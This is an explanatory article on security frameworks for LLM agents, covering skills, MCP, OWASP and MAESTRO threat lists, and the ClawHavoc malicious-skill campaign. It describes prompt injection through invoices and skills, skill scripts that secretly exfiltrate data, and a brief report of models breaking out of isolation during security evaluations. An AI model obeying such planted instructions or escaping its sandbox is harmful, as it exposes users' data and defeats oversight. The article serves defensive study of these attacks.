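# Security frameworks for LLM agents: skill vetting, bills of materials and audit logs

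## Agents, skills and the need for records

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Companies increasingly connect these models to email accounts, file stores and business software, where the model's output triggers real operations. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and equips with tools for acting on other systems. Security frameworks for agents are sets of rules and technical controls that an organisation uses to keep an agent's operations within what it intended and to establish afterwards what happened. They borrow much from ordinary software security, but they have to deal with a program that takes part of its instructions from plain prose, often written by strangers.

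### The model and the harness

A model without tools can only advise. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model usually suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. In an agent, software carries out the steps. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, takes the action the reply specifies and adds the result to the next prompt. It repeats this loop until the task is complete or a limit stops the run.

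That software is the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its state, because the model keeps nothing between calls. In software testing, the word has an older meaning: a program that runs another program against test cases and measures it from outside. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, separates the two senses by timing, since an agent's harness acts during the task. Macedo's definition requires an agent's harness to run the loop, give the model tools, manage the model's input, and contain at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The last requirement matters most for security. The model may ignore a line in the prompt telling it not to delete files, but a rule in the harness that blocks the delete command works whatever the model produces.

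Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness more finely, into eight components. They separate the sandbox from the permission model, which product descriptions tend to merge. The sandbox is a technical boundary around what the agent can reach, such as one project folder and a few network addresses. The permission model determines which actions inside that boundary run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are prohibited. Either can fail on its own, since an agent can destroy the wrong records without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped it.

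The same model can perform and behave very differently in different harnesses, which suggests that a model's name is a poor description of an agent. On a coding benchmark that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the two runs did not have matched computing budgets. They also report a preliminary finding from OpenAI, made after its models broke out of isolation during security evaluations in July 2026. In a new test, the models' propensity to compromise systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under the harness and system prompt of a released product, compared with the research set-up. This figure comes from the developer and from a single test, so it does not support a general multiplier.

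### Reaching tools and other agents

Connecting M applications to N outside systems once took up to M × N separate pieces of software (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace them with one shared format. In the MCP specification, the application that contains the model is the host, a connector inside it is the client, and the service it connects to is the server. A server can offer data, ready-made prompts, and tools, which are functions the model can call. To search a mailbox, the model produces the name of a tool and the search terms, the client sends both to the server in a structured message, and the server runs the search and returns the results.

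The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a version on 28 July 2026 in which every request is self-contained, carrying the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. A header also carries the tool's name, so a gateway (a checkpoint on the network) can allow or refuse a call without opening the message body. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

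MCP links an agent to tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, links it to other agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to authenticate. The publisher may sign the card. (The card's "skills" field lists advertised abilities, which are unrelated to the installable skills described below.) *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the exchange between agents. The first agent sends a message, and the second usually opens a task with an identifier and reports its state, such as working, waiting for input, completed or rejected. The second agent returns whatever the task produces as an artifact. The protocol treats the second agent as opaque, so the first gets the card, the task identifier and the sequence of states, but no information about the second agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

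### An accounts agent

In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. An outside provider hosts the agent's one model. The agent reaches the department's email and file store through MCP. The company has installed one third-party skill, invoice-reconciliation, from a public registry (a catalogue of such add-ons). The skill is at version 1.2.0 and contains one script. When an invoice matches its order, the agent sends a payment request over A2A to a second agent run by another company.

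### Inside a skill

A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic launched the format on 16 October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Li and colleagues count several dozen products that have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Unlike a tool, which performs one operation, a skill describes a procedure that may use several tools in turn.

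Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the only compulsory file is SKILL.md. The invented skill's version might read:

```
---
name: invoice-reconciliation
description: Matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and
  lists differences. Use when a supplier invoice arrives.
metadata:
  author: example-vendor
  version: "1.2.0"
---
1. Save the invoice attached to the email in the invoices folder.
2. Run scripts/reconcile.py on the invoice and its purchase order.
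3. If the totals agree, prepare a payment request. If they differ,
   report the difference to the accounts team.
```

The lines between the dashes are the metadata. Only the name (up to 64 characters) and the description (up to 1,024) are required. The format has no version field, so the number 1.2.0 is in a free-form block where an author can write anything. It has no permissions field either, although *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample skill that contains one. The closest equivalent is the optional `allowed-tools` line, which names tools that the skill may use without further approval. The specification marks it as experimental, and support varies between agents. The body follows the metadata and is ordinary prose with no restrictions on its form. Scripts, reference documents and templates go in subfolders.

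Agents load a skill in three stages, to save space in the model's input:

1. **Metadata.** At startup the harness places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any user request. This takes about 100 tokens a skill, a token being a word or part of one.
2. **Full instructions.** When the model judges from the description that a skill fits the task, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md body. The specification recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens.
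3. **Code and other files.** The agent opens reference files and runs scripts only when the instructions lead it to them.

Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Its instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which the agent reads only when there is a form to fill in. A bundled Python script extracts the form fields, and the agent can run it without loading the script or the PDF into the model's input. This is efficient, and for simple mechanical work it is more reliable than having the model do the extraction.

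It also keeps a script's source code from the model, which, as Li and colleagues note, receives only the output. If `reconcile.py` copied the invoices folder to an outside server and then printed "totals agree", the accounts agent would go on to prepare the payment request. The first stage has a weakness too, because the model chooses a skill based on a description written by the skill's author, who can word it to encourage frequent use.

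### What the user approves

A skill can therefore do harm by two routes, both of which use the agent's privileges. In many set-ups, its code runs with the full local rights of the person who started the agent. Its prose enters the model's input with the same authority as the system prompt, and the harness does not mark it as third-party text. Databases avoid a similar problem by receiving a query and the values to look up through separate channels, so they never execute a value as a command. Li and colleagues observe that skills have no such separation. The skill author's instructions, a supplier's invoice and a script's output all reach the model as text, and the model may follow an instruction in any of them.

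The person who installs the skill sees little of this. Both Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what a user approves and what the skill can then do. In Li and colleagues' notation, *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* is the set of actions that the skill declares in its description or optional fields. The user approves the skill based on *D*, but installing it grants *A*. For the accounts agent, *D* is comparing invoices with orders, while *A* includes sending email from the department's address, deleting files and requesting payments. The approval never expires and covers both reversible and irreversible actions. It is also tied to the skill's identity rather than its contents, so it still applies if someone later alters the skill.

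Liu and colleagues report that in December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill presented as a GIF maker that, after a single approval, silently downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware. In February 2026, attackers used at least 1,184 skills in the ClawHavoc campaign.

Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others thoroughly, which includes reading the bundled files and looking for code dependencies and outside network connections. Such an audit would probably catch a crude attack, but it cannot show everything a skill will do, because how a model acts on the instructions depends on the request and the data it encounters. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes skills as only partly verifiable before use, whereas a reviewer can check an ordinary tool against its schema, the formal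 description of its inputs and outputs.

### Browser extensions, packages and skills

Installing strangers' code is an old habit. Browser extensions add functions to a web browser, and programmers build JavaScript software from packages in the npm registry. Liu and colleagues rate both against MCP servers and skills:

| Add-on | Access when its code runs | Vetting | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Inside a sandbox | Moderate | None |
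| npm package | Full | Minimal | None |
| MCP server | Full | Minimal | Varies |
| Agent skill | Full | Minimal | High |

A skill has roughly the same access as an npm package and gets roughly the same vetting. The main difference is autonomy. A package does what its code specifies when a program calls it, while a skill gives written instructions to a model, which works out what actions to take, sometimes without human supervision.

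The "full" access rating is too blunt for skills today. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local rights in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since added optional isolation modes. Sandboxing therefore depends on the deployment, and companies using skills can choose it. They still have trouble judging how strict the sandbox should be, because skill authors don't have to state what their skills need.

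ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023 and shut down in April 2024, had a stricter design than skills. They ran on the plugin provider's servers, could perform only the operations listed in a manifest (a machine-readable file describing the plugin), and had to pass a review before publication. Li and colleagues attribute their low uptake to two obstacles. Writing a plugin required programming skill, and plugins could not express longer procedures. Skills removed both obstacles, but they also dropped the fixed list of operations and the compulsory review.

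### What the company needs to know

Many methods for controlling skills and keeping records rely on two cryptographic tools. The first is the cryptographic hash, a short, fixed-length string that a function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one character gives a different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can identify the file's exact contents.

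A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly this content, but it is not evidence that the content is harmless.

In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) imagines a finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails. Someone adds an extension advertised as a tool for reconciling the invoices. A week later, a supplier calls because a confidential attachment has gone to an outsider. Nobody can show which extension ran, what it opened or what it sent, and the registry cannot confirm who published the extension or whether it changed after installation.

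The accounts department would need answers to three questions:

- **What may we install?** Someone has to examine invoice-reconciliation 1.2.0 before the agent loads it, and make sure that the folder on the disk remains the one they examined.
- **What is the agent made of?** The department needs a list of the model, the two MCP connections, the skill and its script, in enough detail to tell whether a newly reported flaw affects any of them.
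- **What happened?** It needs a record of events that an outsider could trust, and for payment requests part of that record is in the hands of the company that runs the second agent.

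## Reference architectures and the frameworks built on them

Researchers had proposed answers to all three questions about two years before Anthropic launched skills. In November 2023, a team at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, published a reference architecture for agents, a general design that specifies which parts such a system should have and how they connect. The team intended developers to adapt it. Later security frameworks are mostly lists of threats and recommended controls, and many of those controls have a counterpart in this design.

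### The 2023 architecture

The revised version of the design, in *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), draws on a systematic review of 57 studies. The paper discusses foundation models, a class that includes large language models. Its agent has a part that works out the user's goal, a memory, a planner, and an execution engine that carries out the plan with outside tools and other agents. Most of the security functions are in an additional set of components called "responsible AI plugins". The team was concerned about accountability because an agent's owner, the model's provider and the suppliers of outside tools may share responsibility for what the agent does, and nobody can work out who is responsible for what without a way to trace events.

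Lu and colleagues propose an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for outside tools, agents and models. Their AIBOM records a component's supply-chain details, including risk metrics or credentials that others can verify, and an AIBOM registry holds the procurement information. The idea came from slightly earlier research on software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a piece of software. Several members of the team had taken part in that research.

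The agent can then refuse to run a component whose provenance (the evidence of who made it, from what and by which process) is questionable. Lu and colleagues state this rule in one sentence and give no test for "questionable". They also don't say which part of the agent makes the decision. If the model does, a cleverly worded tool description might influence it, and a check in the harness would avoid this risk.

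The co-versioning registry records which component versions go together. Providers often release fine-tuned variants of a model (copies trained further for a particular purpose), and several can be in use at once. An investigator could use the registry to establish, for example, that an agent's errors began on the day its provider switched models.

The black box recorder stores the input, output and intermediate data of every component, including the model, the outside tools and the other plugins. The record would therefore include what a guardrail blocked as well as what the agent did. Each entry carries a time and a location. Lu and colleagues suggest preserving the entries as evidence in an unalterable log based on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which later changes are easy to detect. They set no rule on what to leave out, although a full record of an agent that reads email would contain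 a lot of confidential correspondence.

Guardrails are a layer between the model and the rest of the system that can block or modify data. Input guardrails act on users' prompts, for example by removing personal information before it reaches the model, and output guardrails alter or withhold what the model produces. Other guardrails check retrieved documents, calls to outside tools and the intermediate steps of a task. For tool calls, the team suggests lists of permitted and prohibited actions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor that exposed a limit of such lists. An attacker could poison the agent's environment so that a harmless permitted command such as `git branch` delivered malicious code. The list made the attack easier because the agent ran permitted commands without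 asking for approval.

The continuous risk assessor monitors risk metrics while the agent runs, to prevent misuse. It is the least developed of these components. Lu and colleagues refer to a separate question bank and catalogue for the metrics.

To evaluate the architecture, the team mapped two existing agent systems onto it: MetaGPT, which divides software development among several agents, and HuggingGPT, which uses a language model to choose other AI models for a task. Both systems fitted, so the team concluded that the architecture was complete and usable. The mapping gives much weaker support for the security components. MetaGPT had guardrails but no recorder, while HuggingGPT kept workflow logs and chat history but had no guardrails. The comparison has no row for the AIBOM registry, the co-versioning registry or the risk assessor. The mapping therefore shows that the template could describe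 agents of the time, but it provides no evidence that the supply-chain controls work.

### A registry for finding tools

In the 2023 architecture, the execution engine searches a registry, a marketplace or the web for tools and agents, and a model may rank the candidates by performance. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, describes 18 design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems. One of them is the tool/agent registry, which the paper summarises as a unified and convenient source from which to select agents and tools. The summary lists discoverability, efficiency, suitability of the tools and scalability as benefits, but not security.

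The catalogue includes guardrails and a component for testing agents, but it has no pattern for the AIBOM registry, the co-versioning registry, the recorder or the risk assessor. This is partly because it focuses on how agents pursue goals and make plans. Still, a developer using only the catalogue could build a marketplace without any check on provenance.

Public skill registries started with little vetting. The *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reports that ClawHub, the main registry for the OpenClaw agent, initially required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old. ClawHub did not require code signing or a security review, but it has since introduced automated scanning.

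### MAESTRO's seven layers

In February 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security industry association, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a framework for threat modelling. Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack each part of a system. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) compares six older methods and considers each insufficient for agents. Microsoft's STRIDE, for example, sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing and tampering. It handles altered data well enough, but it has no category for poisoned training data and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents.

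MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, which come from a reference architecture of Huang's own:

1. **Foundation models.** An attacker might plant a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.
2. **Data operations.** This layer contains databases and the systems that retrieve documents for the model. Someone could insert false or malicious material.
3. **Agent frameworks.** Developers build agents with these toolkits, and a library inside one may contain malicious code.
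4. **Deployment and infrastructure.** Agents run on servers, often in containers, which are packages of software with everything needed to run it. Attackers can tamper with a container before it reaches the server.
5. **Evaluation and observability.** This covers testing, monitoring and logs. An intruder could falsify monitoring data to hide an incident.
6. **Security and compliance.** These controls cut across all the other layers and include agents that work as security tools, which attackers may try to evade or take over.
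7. **Agent ecosystem.** Here agents meet users and business applications. The threats include impersonated agents, manipulated registry listings and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do.

An analyst assigns the parts of a system to these layers, lists the threats in each, and then looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another. The analyst then rates the threats by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and continues to monitor the system. The search across layers is probably the most useful step. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container infrastructure and puts malicious data into the agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update. Three teams that each checked one layer could easily miss how these steps connect.

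In MAESTRO, Huang also warns that attackers can compromise monitoring tools or falsify the data that reaches them, and that logs can leak sensitive information. The 2023 black box recorder is vulnerable to falsified data because an unalterable log protects entries only after the system has written them. If an attacker falsifies the data earlier, the log preserves the false version.

MAESTRO's countermeasures are much less specific than its threats. They include several layers of defence, secure communication between layers, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), with little guidance on how to apply them to a language model. Huang argues that MAESTRO is better than the older methods but presents no trial comparing them.

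Anthropic launched the skill format eight months after MAESTRO appeared, and skills do not fit into just one of MAESTRO's seven layers. OWASP maps malicious skills to five of them, mainly the agent ecosystem. This mapping is reasonable because a malicious skill can come from a registry, load inside a framework and run on a server, but it gives a security team little help in deciding where to put a control first.

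The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for open peer review on 22 June, reworks the framework into ten layers. They follow a new reference architecture in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which groups the layers into three domains. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution; and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

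Participants in a June 2025 workshop called for a common architecture for agents, similar to OSI, the seven-layer model that gives network engineers a shared vocabulary. The field still seems far from agreeing on one, as one organisation moved from seven layers to ten in under 18 months.

### From a threat model to running controls

Once a threat model is written, someone still has to build the controls. AAGATE, which Ken Huang and several co-authors published in October 2025, is a design for software that applies controls while agents run. It follows the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

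In AAGATE, the map function uses MAESTRO to identify threats. The measure function combines two methods for scoring and prioritising vulnerabilities, and the manage function uses the Alliance's guide to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The software is a control plane, a central service that monitors agents and applies policy to them. It runs on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, and its network layer trusts no component by default. An organisation could use this design to give each NIST function a technical counterpart, but the design does not establish how many attacks the system would stop.

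The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), another draft for peer review, combines the Alliance's own control plane with a scheme for granting autonomy. Agents progress from "intern" through "junior" and "senior" to "principal" by demonstrating trustworthiness. The comparison with employees is weak in one respect, because a promoted employee is still the same person, whereas a provider can replace an agent's model overnight. A good record with the old model may be little evidence that the new one is trustworthy. A scheme like this would need something close to the co-versioning registry of 2023, so that a change of model triggers a new assessment.

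### OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP is best known for its lists of ten major risks, which many developers use as checklists. OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, along with practical guides and a deliberately vulnerable application for practising attacks. More than 100 experts worked on the list, according to Zuplo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a guide from a vendor of API gateways. The entries carry the codes ASI01 to ASI10:

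1. **Agent goal hijack:** malicious content in an email or document changes the agent's objective.
2. **Tool misuse and exploitation:** manipulated input makes the agent use a legitimate tool destructively.
3. **Identity and privilege abuse:** an agent inherits credentials and uses them where nobody intended.
4. **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** attackers compromise the tools, plugins, MCP servers or model files that an agent fetches.
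5. **Unexpected code execution:** the agent generates or runs code unsafely.
6. **Memory and context poisoning:** false material in stored data influences later decisions.
7. **Insecure inter-agent communication:** attackers intercept, forge or alter messages between agents.
8. **Cascading failures:** a fault in one agent spreads to others.
9. **Human-agent trust exploitation:** people rely on an agent's output too readily, and attackers take advantage.
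10. **Rogue agents:** an agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully.

The supply-chain entry, ASI04, covers components that an agent fetches at runtime. Conventional software lists can miss these because they usually describe a program as its makers built it. Attacks can also be too fast for periodic reviews. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models, was available for three hours, and Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. A company that reviewed its dependencies weekly would have found out too late, but pinning LiteLLM to a previously checked version would have protected it. Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version, identified by its hash. According to SkillShield, which sells a scanner for skills, OWASP's recommendations for ASI04 include pinning, signed manifests,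 curated registries, sandboxing and kill switches.

MAESTRO already covered the main threats to communication between agents, the subject of ASI07, and the main remedies. Huang describes attackers who intercept messages or pose as a legitimate agent, and recommends secure protocols, mutual authentication and checks on incoming data. Authentication does not help if a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction and the accounts agent follows it, because the resulting payment request will still carry a valid signature. Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, address parts of the problem.

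The ten risks overlap heavily. OWASP's own analysis, which Help Net Security summarises, connects six of them to prompt injection, the insertion of hostile instructions into text that a model reads. A team that counted incidents by risk would therefore count some attacks several times. The list has no entry for record-keeping, even though an investigator would need records to tell most of these risks apart.

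Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* (2026) packages OWASP's list of the top ten security risks for agents as a skill, so that an agent can consult it when reviewing software. A copy on a public registry illustrates the supply-chain problem. It names OWASP's initiative as the author and Microsoft's project as the source, but only in free-form text that anyone could copy into a malicious skill.

### OWASP's list for skills

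OWASP also has a separate list for skills, which it develops as an incubator project, its category for early-stage work. The version numbers are confusing. OWASP (2026) labelled a spring copy "1.0" while still preparing the launch, and then numbered the June draft 0.5. Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers helped review the list, dates the publication of version 1.0 to 17 August 2026. Ankerholz (2026), in *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*, reported the following entries on 28 August:

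| Entry | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| AST01 Malicious skills | Critical | A skill appears legitimate but hides a harmful payload |
| AST02 Supply chain compromise | Critical | Attackers take over accounts or flood a registry that lacks provenance checks |
| AST03 Over-privileged skills | High | A skill has more permissions than its function requires |
| AST04 Insecure metadata | High | Unsigned descriptions allow impersonation and understate permissions |
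| AST05 Untrusted external instructions | High | A skill sends the agent to a web page or remote file that can change |
| AST06 Weak isolation | High | A skill runs with the agent's full access and no sandbox |
| AST07 Update drift | Medium | Installed skills diverge from versions known to be good |
| AST08 Poor scanning | Medium | Mixed prose and code evade scanners that look for known patterns |
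| AST09 No governance | Medium | Developers install skills without approval, oversight or a way to revoke them |
| AST10 Cross-platform reuse | Medium | A skill loses security properties when someone moves it to another agent |

Between the June draft and August, AST05 changed from "unsafe deserialization", a flaw in which a program runs an attacker's code while reading structured data, to a risk involving instructions that a skill fetches from elsewhere. Fetching instructions this way undermines checks made at installation. A reviewer can examine a skill and record its hash, but the hash covers only the skill's folder. If SKILL.md tells the agent to follow the steps on a web page, the owner of that page can change the agent's instructions while the hash stays the same.

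Adversa AI argues that neither package security nor defences against prompt injection adequately cover skills. Package security deals with code that engineers can hash, sign and compare, and defences against prompt injection assume that hostile text arrives as data while the agent is running. A skill, however, may be hostile text that the user deliberately installed. The argument slightly overstates the contrast with packages, because hashes and signatures work just as well on prose. But they don't help with the hard part, which is judging what a model will do with that prose.

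To prevent malicious skills, the June draft of OWASP's list recommends that registries require signatures and reject unsigned installations. It also recommends scanning skills at publication and again at installation, running them in sandboxes, and logging their actions. For the supply chain, it adds pinned dependencies and transparency logs, which are append-only records that can prove that an entry is present and that nobody has removed one. These measures complement each other because a signature doesn't protect against a malicious publisher, and scanning one version doesn't protect against a later version that hasn't been scanned.

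Some of the draft's examples are weaker than its advice. Its sample code for checking a signature reads only one file, although a skill is a folder and the harmful part may be in a script. Its example of a secure skill backs up files and declares permission to read files and make outbound network connections, which would also let a skill steal files. The example includes permission and signature fields that the Agent Skills specification lacks. OWASP has proposed a Universal Skill Format to supply such fields across platforms.

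Ken Huang, who wrote MAESTRO, also leads the skills project, and the project's list maps its risks to MAESTRO's layers. In *Agentic Security*, a set of slides hosted by NIST, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes his work as co-lead of OWASP's agentic list and as OWASP's lead in a NIST consortium. This overlap helps keep terminology consistent, but it also makes agreement between the frameworks weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

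Companies have started to measure their products against these lists. SkillShield reports a detection rate of 99.8% for malicious entries after scanning 33,746 extensions, and Zuplo claims that gateways can directly mitigate at least half of the agentic risks. Microsoft has mapped its agent security toolkit to OWASP's list. These are all self-assessments. A mapping can show buyers which risk a feature is meant to address, but only an independent test can establish whether the feature works.

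### Government standards and guidance

In January 2026, the US government asked for information about the security of AI agents, with comments due by 9 March. OWASP describes this as the first formal US request devoted to the subject. NIST runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims at standards for secure agents that can work with each other.

NIST's proposed overlays are closer to concrete controls. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for one type of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The catalogue already has controls for suppliers, component inventories and audit records, so an agent overlay is useful mainly for interpreting how they apply to agents. For example, an inventory control is of little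 use for an accounts agent until someone decides whether a skill counts as a component and whether a changed paragraph in SKILL.md counts as a new version.

Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance in May 2026. According to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026), the agencies recommend that organisations treat each agent as a distinct party with its own identity, start with low-risk tasks, limit privileges, keep human oversight, and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature. This is more cautious than the Alliance's career ladder, which lets an agent gain autonomy simply by demonstrating that it is trustworthy.

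### What carried over from the early designs

Most of the early components have a recognisable modern equivalent. The table below matches them by function, so a match does not imply direct influence. MAESTRO, for example, builds on a different architecture.

| Component in 2023–24 | Present form | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM registry | AI bills of materials, for which the G7 has set out minimum elements; skill inventories | Lists also have to cover written instructions |
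| Refusal of doubtful components | Signature and provenance checks at installation | OWASP's draft gives a definite rule: reject unsigned skills |
| Co-versioning registry | Pinning and hash verification | The control fixes a version as well as recording it |
| Black box recorder | Audit logs and monitoring | Threat models treat the log as a target |
| Guardrails | Permission manifests, sandboxes and harness rules | Limits can apply to a single skill |
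| Continuous risk assessor | Behavioural monitoring in AAGATE | Monitoring connects to a service that enforces policy |
| Tool/agent registry | Public and private skill registries | Scanning and transparency logs supplement search |

The basic controls are therefore older than skills. The view of the registry has changed most. In 2024 it was seen as a convenient way to find tools, but by 2026 OWASP rated registry compromise as critical. The frameworks also now treat instructions as part of the supply chain. The 2023 architecture applied provenance to tools, agents and models, and its guardrails screened prompts, but it had no category for written procedures from third parties that an organisation installs and keeps.

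Newer guidance also puts more emphasis on dangerous combinations of permissions. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. One malicious prompt can make such an agent send the data out. Help Net Security describes a rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two", that allows an agent at most two of these properties unless a human approves its actions. The accounts agent has all three, because it holds financial records, reads suppliers' invoices and can send email. A guardrail that checks each action separately could miss a leak, because each step may be permissible on its own.

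### Which frameworks are binding

The frameworks cover the three controls unevenly, and most of them are voluntary:

| Framework | Checking skills or components | Listing components | Keeping records | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 architecture | Refusal of doubtful components | AIBOM registry | Black box recorder | No; research design |
| MAESTRO | Registry and component threats | Missing provenance named as a gap | Monitoring and threats to logs | No; version 2 went to peer review in June 2026 |
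| OWASP agentic list | Curated registries, pinning | Signed manifests | No separate entry | No |
| OWASP skills list | Signatures, scanning, sandboxing | Skill inventories, pinned dependencies | Audit logging | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Supplier controls | Component inventory | Audit records | Yes, for US federal agencies; agent overlays proposed in 2025 |

A proposed overlay adds no new duty, even for federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires logging for high-risk AI systems. On 1 September 2026, OWASP (2026) added to the voluntary guidance by announcing an Agent Control Standard and an updated list of risks for language model applications.

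A company can use contracts to make voluntary controls binding on its suppliers. This could work for the provider of the accounts agent's model and the company that runs the second agent, since both do business with the accounts department. The author of a free skill in a public registry usually has no such relationship with the people who install it, so the registry and the company installing the skill have to check it themselves.

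## Malicious and vulnerable skills found in public registries

How carefully a company has to check skills depends partly on how many in the registries are malicious or vulnerable. Estimates published in 2026 ranged from 0.16% to 46.8% of skills. They differ mostly because each team counted different things and confirmed its findings differently, although one attack early in the year was large enough to shift some of the figures by itself.

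### The ClawHavoc campaign

The attack hit ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the antivirus company Antiy's emergency response team, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026 and posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills by 29 January. Antiy reports that seven accounts uploaded 386 more on 31 January, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu. OpenSourceMalware also counted 386 skills in this second wave, but reports that they were uploaded over three days.

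Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, used his OpenClaw assistant to help audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi Security (2026) found that 341 were malicious and attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of these skills contained no malware themselves. They had professional-looking documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, with a "Prerequisites" section listing a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. On Windows, the user had to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and open it with the password supplied. The archive contained a program that recorded keystrokes, and the password kept antivirus scanners from inspecting the contents. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking installer address while it decoded a second, hidden command, which downloaded a script from the attackers'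 server. That script downloaded and ran the malware.

The Mac malware was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, the SSH keys that give access to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro analysed a variant spread through OpenClaw skills and found that it also stole credentials from the password manager KeePass.

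The disguises suggest that the attackers mainly wanted cryptocurrency. Koi counted 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, along with 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills named with misspellings of "ClawHub". Another 17 were advertised as connecting the agent to Google's email, calendar and file services, which could have exposed a company's correspondence.

Koi classed six of the 341 skills separately from the main campaign. Two were working Polymarket search tools, each with one malicious line of code among hundreds of legitimate ones. When the user ran a search, that line gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, which held keys for paid AI services, to an outside address. These three skills are harder to notice than those in the main campaign because they don't ask the user to install anything else.

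OpenClaw's maintainers announced on 3 February that they had removed the skills by hand. They also added a reporting feature that hides any skill reported by three different users. Two days later, Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages from one account, with 14,285 downloads in total.

### Why the ClawHub counts differ

Three figures for the attack are in circulation:

| Counted by | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Where they looked |
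|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository |
| Koi Security | 16 February | 824 | ClawHub after it had grown to over 10,700 skills |

Antiy's figure of 1,184 is higher than Koi's later figure of 824 because Antiy used a historical repository, which keeps packages that the marketplace no longer lists. The 1,184 also includes every kind of malicious skill Antiy found, even the weather skill and the Polymarket backdoor that Koi excludes from ClawHavoc, so it slightly overstates the size of that campaign. Koi's figure seems to be a running total, so dividing it by 10,700 gives only a rough share of 8%.

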